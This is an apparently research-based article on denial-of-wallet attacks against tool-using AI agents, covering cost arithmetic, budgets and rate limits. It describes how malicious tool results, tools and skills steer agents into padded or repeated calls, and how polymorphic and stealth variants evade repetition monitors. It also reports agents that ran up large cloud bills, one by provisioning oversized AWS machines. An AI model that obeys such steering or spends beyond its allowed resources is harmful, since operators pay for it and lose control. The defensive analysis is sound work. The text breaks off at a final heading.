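# Limiting costly and repeated actions by tool-using AI agents under attack

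## How a tool-using agent runs up costs and what an attacker can change

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that carries out the actions the model requests. The model can only produce text. When that text requests an action, such as searching a database, opening a web page or sending a message, the software performs it and adds the result to the model's input. The model then requests another action or finishes. One instruction from a user can therefore lead to dozens of actions without anyone approving each one, and the result can be a large bill, a stream of unwanted messages or a heavy load on someone else's service. The cause may be an ordinary fault, such as a search that never finds what the agent is looking for, or an attacker who has placed misleading text where the agent will read it. Limits on the number, pace and cost of actions bound the damage in both cases.

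### The agent loop

The host is the program that runs the agent. It calls the model, executes the tools and controls the model's next input. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes the cycle in the documentation for its Agent SDK, a kit for building agents. The host sends the model the user's request, standing instructions, definitions of the available tools and the conversation so far. The model replies with text, one or more tool calls, or both. A tool call names a function and supplies its arguments. The host runs the function, appends the output (the tool result) to the conversation, and calls the model again with the longer conversation. The loop ends when the model replies without a tool call.

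exe.dev's *Expensively Quadratic*, by the makers of the coding agent Shelley, shows this whole loop in ten lines of code, none of which counts anything. Unless the host adds a limit, the run lasts as long as the model keeps requesting tools. Each request depends on the text in the model's context, including every earlier tool result.

An agent may also start sub-agents, each of which handles part of the task in its own loop. In Anthropic's kit, a sub-agent returns only its final answer, which keeps the main conversation short, but the sub-agent's own model calls still cost money. The basic usage figure in the kit's closing report covers only the main loop, so a developer who wants the total cost including sub-agents has to read a different field.

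### A shop's support agent

An imaginary online shop has a support agent that answers customers in a chat window. The host gives the agent four tools: `search_orders` looks up orders in the shop's own database and is free, `web_lookup` queries a paid search service at $0.01 a call, `send_sms` texts a customer for $0.05, and `issue_refund` refunds up to $50. A customer asks where a parcel is. The agent finds the order, looks up the carrier's service notices, texts the customer a new delivery date and sends a short reply in the chat. This takes four model calls and three tool calls, and the tool calls cost $0.06 in total.

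Even this small exchange has three kinds of cost. Model providers charge by the token, which is a word or part of a word, and set separate prices for the text a model reads (input) and the text it writes (output).

Tool use adds further charges. OpenAI lists web search at $10 per 1,000 calls, the same one cent per call as in the example, and also bills the retrieved text at the model's token rate. Its hosted containers, rented machines on which an agent can run code, cost $0.03 to $1.92 per 20-minute session, depending on size. Payments such as refunds are also tool costs, and they are usually much larger than any service fee.

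Side effects are the remaining kind. A text message costs the shop five cents, but a customer who receives forty in one evening has reason to complain. That harm doesn't appear on any invoice, and the shop cannot unsend the messages. The table shows what forty calls to a single tool would do.

| Tool | Charge per call | Forty calls | Other harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| `search_orders` | none | $0 | load on the order database |
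| `web_lookup` | $0.01 | $0.40 | less of the search quota left for other customers |
| `send_sms` | $0.05 | $2.00 | forty texts on a customer's phone |
| `issue_refund` | up to $50 | up to $2,000 | money the shop may never recover |

A limit of forty calls per tool would be more than enough for order searches but far too high for refunds. A budget that counted only tokens would not count refunds at all. For a similar reason, Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026) limit tokens and tool calls separately in *Bounded Autonomy*. Their host keeps a single total of input and output tokens across all model calls, and sets independent limits on the number of tool calls, their duration and the size of their results.

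### Why cost grows faster than the number of calls

Tool charges rise in step with the number of calls. Token costs do not, because the host sends the accumulated conversation again each time. Let the starting prompt be P tokens long and let every tool result add T tokens. The first model call reads P tokens, the second P + T, the third P + 2T, and the nth P + (n−1)T. Adding these up over N calls gives

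N·P + N(N−1)/2 · T

input tokens. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Billable State*, use the same formula, which leaves out the text the model itself writes and so slightly understates the total. The first term grows in proportion to N and the second roughly with its square.

If P = 2,000 and T = 1,000 for the support agent, twenty calls process 40,000 + 190,000 = 230,000 input tokens. Forty calls process 80,000 + 780,000 = 860,000, so doubling the number of calls multiplies the input tokens by 3.7. The first call reads 2,000 tokens, and the fortieth reads 41,000.

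Prompt caching lowers the price of this repetition. The provider stores the results of processing text and charges less when the next request begins with the same text. Anthropic lists cached reads for Claude Opus 5.5 at $0.20 per million tokens, one twentieth of the ordinary input price. Writing text to the cache for five minutes costs 1.25 times the ordinary input price. The bills below apply these prices to the support agent, excluding output and assuming the cache doesn't expire mid-run.

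| Model calls | Input tokens | Cost without caching | Cost with caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65,000 | $0.26 | $0.07 |
| 20 | 230,000 | $0.92 | $0.15 |
| 40 | 860,000 | $3.44 | $0.37 |
| 80 | 3,320,000 | $13.28 | $1.05 |

Caching lowers the cost in every row, but part of the cost still grows with the square of the number of calls. Cached reads account for 28% of the bill at 20 calls and 62% at 80, and each doubling of the number of calls multiplies the total by a larger factor than the previous doubling.

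Coding agents run for much longer than a support chat, but their real bills have the same composition. Peng, Lin and Lee (2026), in *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents*, metered one developer's agent for 28 days. It made 31,901 requests averaging about 480,000 prompt tokens each. Of the $8,785 total, cached reads cost $7,601 and the model's output cost $504. In the conversation that exe.dev analyzed, which cost about $12.93, cached reads had reached half of the cost by 27,500 tokens and 87% by the end. These samples are small, but Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, ran eight models on 500 software-repair tasks and also found that input drove the cost. In their breakdown of spending by one of the models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, cached reads were the largest item in every phase of the work.

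exe.dev points out that the square term depends on tokens multiplied by calls, so the same material costs less in fewer, larger pieces. If the support agent fetched its results in 20 portions of 2,000 tokens instead of 40 portions of 1,000, it would process 420,000 input tokens instead of 860,000. A host that cuts long results into small pages to save money may therefore end up spending more. The model's context window, the most text it can take in at once, limits how large the prompt can grow. Anthropic's kit replaces older history with a summary when a conversation nears that limit. From then on the prompt stops growing, though each call remains expensive. With a window of a million tokens, the support agent would need nearly a thousand calls to reach the limit in 1,000-token portions.

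Costs vary between runs of the same task even without an attack. Bai and colleagues ran each task four times with each model. On average, the most expensive run cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and in extreme cases token use differed thirtyfold between runs of the same task. In the expensive runs, agents went back to view and edit the same files more often, without better results. When asked to predict their token use in advance, every model guessed too low, and predicted and actual counts correlated at 0.39 at best. A limit set close to the typical cost will therefore stop some runs that are not under attack, and the agent's own forecast is a poor basis for setting a better limit.

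### Denial of wallet

An attack that aims to run up the victim's bill is called denial of wallet. The term comes from serverless computing, in which a cloud provider runs a customer's functions on demand, on as many machines as the traffic requires, and charges the customer for the running time. In a conventional denial-of-service attack, a flood of requests overwhelms a server and takes the site down. A serverless platform adds capacity to handle the same flood, and the site's owner pays for it.

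In PortSwigger's *Attackers look to drain their victims’ cloud computing resources*, the security consultant Scott Piper traces the idea behind "Denial of Wallet" attacks to a 2008 blog post on "Economic Denial of Sustainability", and the phrase itself to a Twitter user in 2013. Kelly, Glavin and Barrett (2021), in *Denial of Wallet*, formally defined the attack as the intentional, mass and continual invocation of serverless functions, resulting in the victim's financial exhaustion. They knew of no publicly recorded case when they wrote. They also observed that an attacker could send requests slowly enough to pass for ordinary traffic, since the damage would still accumulate.

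A customer of a serverless platform can cap invocations or spending, but an attacker who drives usage up to the cap takes the service offline. OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, described this problem, which also applies to agents, in an early report on serverless risks. It concluded, "There is no actual protection that is not resulting in DoS" (denial of service). This is true of a single cap on a whole account, but a cap on one run or one customer can leave everyone else unaffected.

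OWASP later extended the term to language models. Its *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* describes denial of wallet as a high volume of operations that exploits pay-per-use pricing, and recommends rate limits, user quotas and restrictions on queued and total actions. Unbounded consumption rose from tenth in OWASP's 2025 list to sixth in the 2026 revision, according to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*. In OWASP's scenario the attacker has to generate the operations, but a tool-using agent can generate them for the attacker. Zhang and colleagues applied the term to this case. A tool result that an attacker has altered stays in the conversation, so the victim pays for it again at every later call, and its content may prompt the agent to make more calls.

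### What the attacker controls

Steering means influencing an agent's actions through text it reads, which may be a web page, a document, an error message or any other tool result. In the threat model of Zhang and colleagues, the operator has already connected the agent to a legitimate remote service, and the attacker gains control of what that service returns. The attacker can watch the requests that reach the service and adapt later answers to them. The attacker cannot reach the user's task, the host's instructions, tool list and budget settings, or the credentials for the model provider. Chen and colleagues let the attacker control a wider range of text, including database records and error messages, but likewise protect the host, so the attacker cannot alter its ledger, its budget rules or its tests of whether a task is complete.

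The shop's agent has several such openings. `web_lookup` returns pages that strangers wrote. `search_orders` reads the shop's own database, but an order may contain a delivery note that a customer typed at checkout. The customer's chat messages are also untrusted, although Zhang and colleagues assume the user is honest.

In the cost formula, the attacker can raise T by padding a result and N by making another call look useful. A padded result does the most harm early in a run. If a 20,000-token result replaces the usual 1,000-token one after the first of forty calls, the 39 later calls each read 19,000 extra tokens. That adds 741,000 tokens, which nearly doubles the total. The attacker can also steer the agent into writing long replies, which providers charge for at the higher output rate, and can influence the arguments of tool calls, such as the search terms, the recipient of a message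 or the amount of a refund. Chen and colleagues describe false errors that lead an agent to retry with modified parameters. They count an attack as successful even when the agent completes its task, because the victim has still paid for the waste.

Zhang and colleagues do not assume that a model always follows the cue to continue. They also do not estimate how often attackers gain control of a connected service or discuss why attackers would want to. The danger is still concrete enough to plan for, because attack sessions in their experiments cost as much as $3.40 at list prices.

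Limits are more reliable when the host enforces them than when they are written in the prompt. If the prompt tells the model to make at most five lookups, the model reads that instruction alongside the attacker's text, which can outweigh it. A counter in the host's memory changes only when the host changes it. Someone who can run code on the host could switch off any counter, so protecting against that person requires securing the machine. An attacker who sees the incoming requests can infer a limit from when the requests stop, so a limit should work even when its value is known.

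### Why blocking identical calls fails

A common precaution is the exact-match check, which flags a tool call if an earlier call had the same tool name and arguments. Suppose the support agent calls `web_lookup` for page 1 of a carrier's strike notices, and the result suggests that the relevant notice is on page 2. The agent requests page 2, then page 3. Each call has a new page number, so the check never flags one. Zhang and colleagues describe two successive document searches that differ only in `page=1` and `page=2`. Rewording a query also avoids the check, because "parcel strike dates" and "dates of parcel strike" are different strings. Over forty rounds, the shop pays $0.40 in search fees and the agent uses 860,000 input tokens, while the check records forty distinct calls.

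The host cannot simply forbid paging, because the agent has a good reason to read several pages of `search_orders` when a customer has a long order history. Comparing calls more loosely catches some of the variants but introduces other errors.

### Four families of limit

Caps on counts limit the number of model calls in one run (a step cap), or the number or total effect of calls to one tool or group of tools (a per-tool quota). Repetition checks look for calls that resemble earlier ones, or for runs whose actions no longer change the state of the task. Spending budgets limit the money or tokens that a run, a user or an account can use. Rate limits restrict the number of actions per period of time. If the host counts actions across sessions, rate limits also restrain an attacker who starts a new chat each time the old one ends.

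## Runaway agents in real use

Agents have run up large bills and caused other damage without any attacker. To the host, such a run can look just like one that an attacker is directing. Recorded accidents show how fast an agent can spend money and which faults trigger the spending.

### An accounting agent and a failed tool

An agent at a global financial-services company ran up about $50,000 in cloud charges in under an hour. Mandiant, Google Cloud's security consultancy, reported the case in *AI risk and resilience* (2026). Pogorelec's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026) also covers it, and Churchill's *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (2026) gives more detail. The company used the agent to reconcile anomalies in its accounting ledger and gave it direct read and write access to internal billing databases. The agent's formatting tool failed on a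 record with a corrupted null value, meaning a field without usable content. The agent kept trying to correct the record, making more than 15,000 expensive calls to paid services and disrupting live business transactions.

That is more than four calls a second. A large model usually takes longer than a quarter of a second to answer, so many of the calls probably ran in parallel or came in batches from one model reply. A step cap that counts only model turns could miss most calls made in batches. The average price of about $3.30 a call is also high. The fortieth model call of the shop's support agent costs about $0.16 in input tokens without caching, roughly a twentieth as much.

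Churchill argues that a billing dashboard or a spending alert would have come too late, and that the host should check a budget and a call rate before each paid action. At the average pace and price, a cap of 200 calls would have stopped the agent in under a minute, after about $670. The same cap would have protected the ledger less, since even 200 attempts to write to live financial records can do harm. For the ledger, Churchill proposes that the agent only suggest corrections, which a person or a second check then applies.

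Churchill goes too far in claiming that adversarial testing could not have caught the fault because there was no adversary. A tester who made the formatting tool fail repeatedly would probably have seen the same loop, and anyone able to put a malformed value into the ledger could have started it on purpose. The false errors that Chen and colleagues describe exploit the same tendency to retry.

### Oversized machines for a hobby network

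DN42 is a network where hobbyists practise using the internet's routing technology. In *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42*, Lan Tian (2026), a participant, describes an agent's attempt to join the network. On 9 May 2026 an account presenting itself as an AI agent asked DN42's administrators to register it so that it could index the network. It said it had until the following week, when its key for Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud platform, would expire.

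Most machines on DN42 are small rented servers. According to InfoQ (2026), the agent nevertheless decided that it needed five machines with 48 virtual processors each, plus load balancers and other services, to scan them at 20 gigabits per second with spare capacity. It then applied its template, a file listing the AWS resources to create, several times, duplicating the whole installation. The operator had given it full access to AWS and noticed the cost about a day later, when AWS charged their card $6,531.30. AWS later reduced the bill to $1,894.

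The agent spent about $270 an hour, more slowly than in the accounting case, but far fewer actions could have caused the spending. One call can rent a machine that costs money every hour until someone switches it off. A quota on calls is therefore poor protection, and stopping the agent does not stop the machines. The host would have to limit how many machines the agent may run at once, how large they are and how long they run. The expiring key set a time limit of about a week, but the agent could spend freely until then.

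The case was only partly an accident. Lan Tian's section headings include "Gaslighting the AI Agent", "Wasting AWS Egress Traffic" and "Trying LLM Tarpits Against This Agent". Egress traffic is data leaving the cloud, for which AWS charges, and a tarpit is a site that generates endless text to keep an automated reader busy. Participants who could reach the agent only through what it read were evidently trying to waste its operator's money. The agent chose the machines itself, but the operator could not have worked out from the total on the card statement how much of the bill came from that choice and how much from the participants.

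Logan Kelly, writing for the software vendor Waxell, cautions that the original request and the operator's email about the bill are not public. The story therefore rests on Lan Tian's account and what the operator reported. One participant in the network's chat suspected a scam from the start but couldn't see what anyone would gain from it.

### A catalogue of reported overruns

In *Token Budgets*, Khan (2026) catalogues 63 confirmed budget overruns from 2023 to 2026 in 21 open-source agent projects. Khan also tests software for enforcing a budget, but the catalogue is the paper's main contribution.

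Khan began with projects on the code-sharing site GitHub that had at least 1,000 stars from users. A project qualified if it offered a cost or token limit, or if the title of a user's report mentioned runaway spending. Khan then searched the projects' public fault reports for terms such as "budget", "infinite loop" and "runaway", and kept 110 of 167 candidates. Each report had to give a dollar loss or a multiplied token count, describe a specific mechanism, or show that a maintainer had acknowledged the problem. The 110 entries consist of the 63 overruns, 28 gaps that maintainers acknowledged, 14 requests for a budget feature and 5 borderline cases.

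The table shows how Khan sorted all 110 entries by mechanism, so its counts cover more than the confirmed overruns.

| Mechanism | Entries | Frameworks affected |
|---|---|---|
| Retry loops | 27 | 12 |
| Poor visibility of costs | 22 | 9 |
| Growing context | 13 | 7 |
| Growing storage | 13 | 5 |
| No budget feature | 12 | 6 |
| Delegation to several agents | 11 | 6 |
| Settings silently dropped on the way to the model provider | 6 | 3 |
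| Images and other media | 6 | 2 |

Operators don't notice a retry that costs a few cents, so a loop of retries can cost thousands of dollars before anyone looks. Delegation can also cause overspending, even when the system checks the budget before each call. If several sub-agents check the same remaining budget at the same moment, each can find enough money for its own call, but the calls together exceed the budget.

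Some overruns began in components meant to keep the agent manageable. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a fault made the step that condenses long conversations repeat, and one user spent $235 in four days. In the Mastra framework, a component that uses a model to observe the agent's work consumed up to two million tokens in a single call. Anyone using a second model to watch for loops should count its tokens too.

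Limits can also cause problems, and the catalogue contains examples. A maintainer of the agent library smolagents said the developers had decided against shortening the record of an agent's steps "because that would introduce silent errors". A shortened tool result may lack the one line the agent needed. One of the multi-agent examples in the documentation of Pydantic AI, another framework, failed because it hit the framework's default token limit. This is a false interruption, in which a limit stops a legitimate run.

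The classification is more reliable for the type of entry than for the mechanism behind it. Two people labelled the entries independently, and Khan measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.837 for whether an entry was a fixed bug, an unfixed bug, a maintainer's statement or a feature request, but only 0.44 for the eight mechanisms. The raters reliably identified only two mechanisms, media (0.65) and poor visibility of costs (0.78), so the exact count for retry loops deserves little weight.

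The figure of 63 is also less reliable than the 0.837 makes it look. The raters labeled 82 of the 110 entries as bugs. The 63 confirmed overruns come from a separate grouping that Khan made for description, and filtering the published data by label does not reproduce it. Khan says the scheme's weakest distinction is between unfixed bugs and feature requests. For example, a user who asks how to control spending may be reporting a loss, requesting a feature, or both.

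### What the counts say about frequency

The catalogue shows that the same kind of failure recurs in projects by different teams. It does not show how often agents overspend, because Khan picked projects partly for having cost problems and did not count the runs that ended normally. Entries rose from 25 in 2024 to 52 in 2025, but the number of agent projects and users also grew, so Khan does not treat the increase as a rising failure rate.

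To test the effect of the selection, Khan took 20 popular agent projects without filtering for cost problems and found candidate cases in 12. One person coded this second sample, and many of the entries are based on a title and a first comment. The sample makes it less likely that the pattern is an artefact of the search terms. It doesn't give a failure rate either, because a project with one complaint counts the same as a project with fifty.

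The catalogue is just as uninformative about how large losses can get. Its largest loss, reported by a single user, is about $2,150 and dominates the total. The accounting agent cost more than twenty times as much. Public fault reports for open-source software leave out closed platforms and anything a company records only internally, so $2,150 is not a good estimate of the maximum loss.

Khan observes that maintainers often repaired a reported fault within a day or two, which means that slow repairs were not the main problem in those cases. Khan also observes that no entry describes an overrun that was prevented before it cost a user money. This follows largely from the method, because users seldom file a report about money they did not lose.

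*Agent-Inflicted Damage*, a broader count by the security vendor Cyera, identifies 344 cases of damage by agents in businesses between September 2023 and May 2026, 188 of them without an outside attacker. Runaway bills are a small part of this. Among the 137 incidents that did real damage to systems, money or users' interests, the text counts 19 cases of financial harm and the accompanying chart counts 10, and these include trading losses as well as runaway bills. Deleted data and code were far more common on either count, at 65 or 69 cases. A budget does little to prevent deletions, because an agent can delete a database with one cheap call.

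### Unbounded loops in source code

Users report a loop after it has caused them a loss. In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched for loops in source code instead. Their tool, IAL-Scan, uses static analysis (examining a program without running it) to look for what they call infinite agentic loops. These are paths through a program that can repeatedly trigger model calls, tool calls or other agent actions with no effective limit.

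IAL-Scan first translates code written for any of eight agent frameworks into a common description of its loops, model calls, tool calls, limits and additions to the conversation. It links these in a graph and picks out cycles that reach a costly action or make the conversation grow. Then it checks whether a limit covers the whole cycle. A limit on an inner loop does not count if an outer loop can restart the inner one. An exit that depends on the model's output does not count either. Finally, a language model filters out candidates that look harmless.

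Hou and colleagues ran the tool on 6,549 Python projects. The static stage produced 340 candidates, and the filter reduced them to 74. Two of the researchers reviewed each of these by hand and confirmed 68 unbounded loops in 47 projects. The other six were false alarms because the loops had limits that the tool did not detect, such as a framework's default of three iterations.

Retries without a limit were the most common pattern, accounting for 17 of the 68 loops. Another 16 were tool-call loops that ended only when the model stopped requesting tools, and 14 were conversations among several agents with no maximum number of turns. The rest were workflow cycles (9), messages that fed back into the agent (7), and delegation or evaluation steps that restarted it (5). Retries are also the most common fault in Khan's table, at about a quarter. The similar shares may be chance, but retries ranked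 first in both counts even though the methods differed.

One confirmed loop was in the open-source project bisheng, in a function that calls models from the company Moonshot. The function keeps calling the model for as long as each reply ends with a tool request. If the request is for a web search, the function adds it and a matching tool message to the conversation before calling the model again. If the request is for any other tool, the code leaves the inner loop that goes through the tool requests, but the outer loop calls the model again with the conversation unchanged. Because its input is the same, the model may well repeat the request.

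This loop is hard to limit because the rest of the program calls the function as if it were a single model call. A step cap outside the function would count one step, however many calls the function made. A customer-service assistant published by NVIDIA had a similar fault. When the model returned an empty answer, the code added a message asking for a proper one and tried again, with no maximum number of attempts. Such loops can start by chance, but an untrusted user can also trigger them. Hou and colleagues assume an attacker who cannot change the code and can only supply inputs, such as documents or requests, that keep the agent retrying or searching.

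The 47 affected projects, 0.7% of those examined, had a confirmed flaw of one kind, but the researchers did not observe any resulting bills. The 0.7% is a minimum, because checking alerts from two other methods on a subset of 264 projects revealed seven loops that IAL-Scan had missed. IAL-Scan's language-model filter also gives varying results, and in three runs on the same candidates the tool found 68, 64 and 60 of the confirmed loops. OpenAI's Codex, a general coding agent, found 50 of the 68 when given three minutes per project, and raised 140 alerts in all. Developers can use either method to find missing limits, but neither can certify that a program has no missing limits.

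Static analysis also has gaps that a better tool would not close. The source code does not show how often a model will take the path back or what each round will cost. Hou and colleagues explicitly exclude runs that stay within the code's limits but make no progress on the task. If the shop's support agent had a step cap of 40, its forty rounds of paging through strike notices would be such a run, and IAL-Scan would not flag it. The tool would also have missed the DN42 agent's choice of machines, because the agent made that choice while it was running.

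## Experiments in which an attacker raises an agent's costs

In *Breaking Agents* (2024), researchers made agents repeat commands until they reached the maximum number of iterations. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) cites earlier research in which malicious text set off endless loops of actions more than 80% of the time. An agent in a loop often fails its task, which gives the user a reason to investigate. Most later experiments use attacks that let the agent finish correctly, so the user can detect them only from the bill or the delay.

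### Malicious tools and add-ons

Many agents use tools from outside suppliers, often through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for a tool server to describe its functions to an agent and return results. The model reads both the descriptions and the results, so a malicious supplier can steer the agent through either.

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Max Tokens*, turned ordinary tool servers into malicious ones by changing only their text. The altered server returns the same answer as the original, but only after the agent has made several more calls, each with long filler text in its arguments. The researchers ran 464 queries through six models, including Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Large, and counted the tokens each model wrote. Mistral Large had the largest increase, from an average of 87 tokens per query to 57,255, or 658 times as many. The smallest increase was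 66-fold. An automated search had refined the malicious text, but even a hand-written version made the models write 33,000 to 71,000 tokens per query.

The agents usually still gave the right answer. With Llama on one of the two test sets, 96.2% of the attacked queries produced both the long chain of calls and a correct answer, compared with a normal success rate of 98.1%. The difference was larger for other models, up to 19 percentage points, though in some of those queries the agent may have answered correctly without following the chain.

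The attack needed few calls. Zhou and colleagues gave a competing attack six tool calls per query to match their own attack's budget. At six calls, Mistral Large would have written about 9,500 tokens per call, and a cap of ten calls would never have taken effect. The attack also harms operators who run models on their own machines, because other work on the same hardware slowed by about half. These results come from a simulator with prepared tool results and queries that each needed a single tool, so a deployed agent may behave differently.

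In *Overthinking Loops in Agents*, Lee, Jang and colleagues (2026) added 14 malicious tools to an agent's normal set. The text of each tool directs the agent to make another call, and the chain eventually returns to a tool the agent has already used. Each call looks reasonable alone. The researchers gave a coding agent with 44 ordinary tools seven programming problems and ran each configuration five times. Total tokens read and written rose between 5.5-fold and 142-fold, depending on the model. In a general-purpose agent with 100 ordinary tools per query, the largest increase was 14.6-fold.

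In most comparisons, the agent used at least as many tokens with a mix of ordinary and malicious tools as with the malicious tools alone. Lee and colleagues suggest that ordinary calls between the malicious ones make the repetition less regular, which would also make it harder for a host to detect.

This attack often made the model's answer wrong. Accuracy on graduate-level science questions barely changed for most models, but on a set of programming tasks three models fell below 10% correct. The experimenters had to stop some runs of the coding agent that never finished. They allowed up to 1,000 turns per session, so the highest multipliers partly reflect that limit. They tested only open models, because attacking a commercial service could have broken its terms of use.

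Neither experiment shows how a complete, deployed agent would respond. *Clawdrain* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested an attack on OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent that users extend with "skills", which are packages of instructions and scripts. The malicious skill requires several rounds of pointless verification before it releases the correct answer. The first version of the paper reported six to seven times the normal number of tokens. The newest version tests Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at three attack strengths, and reports between 2.74 and 16.4 times the normal input.

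Some models avoided writing out the filler that the skill required. DeepSeek soon wrote a small script to produce it, which kept the model's own output below 4,000 tokens. The extra rounds still cost money because the host resent the whole conversation each time, and DeepSeek's input was close to 2.8 times the normal amount at every attack strength. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did worse at the highest strength, reading 310,000 tokens at a cost of $1.01 without returning the expected result.

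Dong and colleagues compare attacked requests with a typical ordinary request rather than with the same task without the attack. The choice of baseline can change the measured increase considerably. Gemini's increase was 16.4-fold relative to the typical request, but 8.9-fold in one run at the same strength that they compared with a matched ordinary run.

### Six attacks through a trusted tool

Zhang and colleagues assume an attacker who needs no new tool or skill, only control over the results of a service already in use. Their test program, DoW-Bench, contains six such attacks. Five change only the results of one tool. In the sixth, the cross-tool attack, the attacker controls three tools and changes their descriptions as well as their results.

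In the direct attack, every tool result contains padding and a reason to make another call. The amount of padding stays about the same, so a check for repeated passages or steady prompt growth can detect the attack. The polymorphic attack evades these checks by varying the format and length of the results, for example by returning a table on one turn and a written summary on the next.

The cross-tool attack spreads the calls over its three tools, each of which refers the agent to another. A quota of ten calls per tool would allow thirty calls. The stealth attack begins with short, ordinary-looking results and enlarges them later, which defeats a monitor that checks later results less closely than the first few. In the scheduled attack, the results grow on a fixed timetable and indicate that the answer is not yet certain enough. Each step adds little, so a check for sudden jumps may miss the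 growth.

The sixth attack, which the researchers call weaponized output, gets the model to write long analyses while adding little text to the tool results. A monitor that measures only incoming text therefore misses most of the cost.

None of the six adapts to the host's defences. An attacker who noticed where runs stop could keep each result just below the limit, and would probably do more damage than these tests show. The six also omit false errors that provoke retries, which Chen and colleagues treat as a separate route of attack. This gap is serious because retries were the most common fault in both Khan's catalogue of overruns and the code search by Hou and colleagues.

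The core experiment consists of 243 runs, 208 of them attacks and 35 ordinary. It covers six model families: Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen 3 235B, Nemotron 120B, Mistral Large, and OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. Most of these are older models; GPT-4o, for example, dates from 2024. The agent could choose whether to call the tool, and the researchers kept the runs in which it did not.

### What the amplification factor measures

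Zhang and colleagues divide all the input tokens of a session by the input tokens of its first model call. If p₁ is the input of the first call, p₂ that of the second, and so on up to call N, their cost amplification factor is

(p₁ + p₂ + … + p_N) / p₁

The highest factor in the 243 runs was 14,293. The factor divides a run's total input tokens by the length of its starting prompt, not by the tokens an ordinary run would use, so a long run with no attacker also scores high. For example, the shop's support agent starts with a 2,000-token prompt and processes 860,000 input tokens over forty calls, which gives a factor of 430. If its starting prompt were only 200 tokens long, the same forty calls would process 788,000 tokens and the factor would be 3,940. The shop would pay slightly less, but the factor would be about nine times as high.

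The factor also varied widely between repetitions. In eleven runs of the polymorphic attack on Llama 3.3, its standard deviation was about three times its mean. A few very long runs can therefore account for most of an average, and a test with two or three repetitions may miss them.

### What the attacked sessions cost

Dollar costs are easier to interpret. Zhang and colleagues added 13 attacked runs on four more models, for a total of 256 runs. They could apply list prices to 78 of these, which are shown in the table.

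| Attack | Priced sessions | Median cost | Highest cost | Sessions above $0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 16 | $1.293 | $3.404 | 14 |
| Polymorphic | 14 | $1.074 | $2.994 | 12 |
| Cross-tool | 3 | $0.359 | $1.066 | 2 |
| Stealth | 19 | $0.582 | $0.715 | 17 |
| Weaponized output | 3 | $0.062 | $0.808 | 1 |
| Scheduled | 14 | $0.083 | $1.368 | 5 |
| None | 9 | $0.014 | $0.025 | 0 |

Of the 69 attacked sessions, 51 cost more than $0.10, and the most expensive cost $3.40. No ordinary session cost more than $0.025. These prices include no discount for cached input, so a host that uses caching would pay less.

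The direct attack cost the agent the most and is the easiest to detect. A host that blocked it would still face the polymorphic attack, which cost nearly as much. The stealth and scheduled attacks typically cost less, so an attacker who uses them gives up some damage for a better chance of going unnoticed. The cross-tool and weaponized-output attacks were each run in only three sessions, which is too few to rank them.

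The ranking of the attacks can differ by model. Llama 3.3 ended all nine of its direct-attack runs within two turns, with an average amplification factor of 23. The quieter stealth and scheduled attacks kept it working longer and reached average factors of 386 and 117, respectively.

Across 24 combinations of model family and attack, the factor correlated strongly with the average number of turns, at 0.79. Part of this correlation is arithmetic, because every extra call adds to the numerator. But a separate test that fixed the length at four turns also supports the conclusion that the large costs arise when the agent runs for many turns, and that padding makes little difference to the bill over a few. In that test, with two model providers, the direct attack cost only 1.25 and 1.31 times as much as an ordinary run, and the stealth attack cost 0.88 and 1.00 times as much.

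Some of the difference between $3.40 and $0.025 may come from the work itself, because the ordinary sessions used a different task. The researchers also ran their live tests under turn and budget caps, but the records of the core runs do not include the maximum number of turns, so it is unclear whether the most expensive sessions ended on their own or reached a cap. If they reached a cap, they could have cost more without it.

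A smaller check on GPT-5.5 did use the same task in all eight sessions, which was to retrieve a three-page document. In some sessions, the researchers added 400 tokens of padding to the tool results. Padding only the first result added about 400 tokens to every later call, while padding every result added 404, then 812, then 1,214 tokens to successive calls. The agent fetched the same three pages and completed the task in every session. This confirms on a newer model that padding stays in the conversation and that the host pays for it repeatedly. The researchers did not try to make the agent continue, so the check does not show whether GPT-5.5 would resist the steering that produced the largest bills.

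### Attackers who only send requests

An attacker does not need to control a tool if the agent takes requests from the public. In *Autonomy Comes with Costs*, Luo, Dai and colleagues tested 20 open-source agents, all running on GPT-4.1, by acting as an ordinary user who can only send prompts through a web interface. Their attacks targeted the machine's memory and disk space, which an agent can fill until the machine stops responding.

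The tool AgentDoS searches an agent's source code for operations that store data and works out when the agent releases the data, which may be after one exchange, at the end of the chat, or never. A language model then writes prompts to trigger these operations and revises them according to how much memory or disk they use. If the agent stops responding, AgentDoS records a possible flaw. It found 36 previously unknown flaws in 16 of the 20 agents tested, and the researchers confirmed all of them by hand. Testing an agent took about six hours and $44 of model use on average, so many attackers could afford a similar search.

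One agent limited the number of turns in a chat and the duration of a download, which kept each file to roughly 300 MB. But it never deleted the files, so an attacker could fill the disk by repeatedly opening new chats. Another agent did not limit how many times a single request could make it load the same large file into memory. The test machines had only the minimum memory and disk space that each agent required, or 4 GB of memory and 10 GB of disk space where the developers gave no figure. A larger machine would take longer to fill, but the flaw would remain.

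The true number of flaws is probably well above 36. Luo and colleagues calculate that AgentDoS found 36 of the 38 known flaws (94.7%). They found the other two by checking a random 5% of the code locations that AgentDoS had not flagged, which suggests that it missed about forty in total, although an estimate from two cases is very rough. AgentDoS also found nothing in bisheng, where Hou and colleagues confirmed an unbounded loop of model calls, a different kind of fault from the one AgentDoS searches for.

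Harmless requests can also use up a machine's resources. When users asked for short tasks, the agents in *Agents of Chaos* readily started background processes with no end condition. Such a process keeps running after the agent has finished, like the machines the DN42 agent rented.

### A customer with a truthful tool

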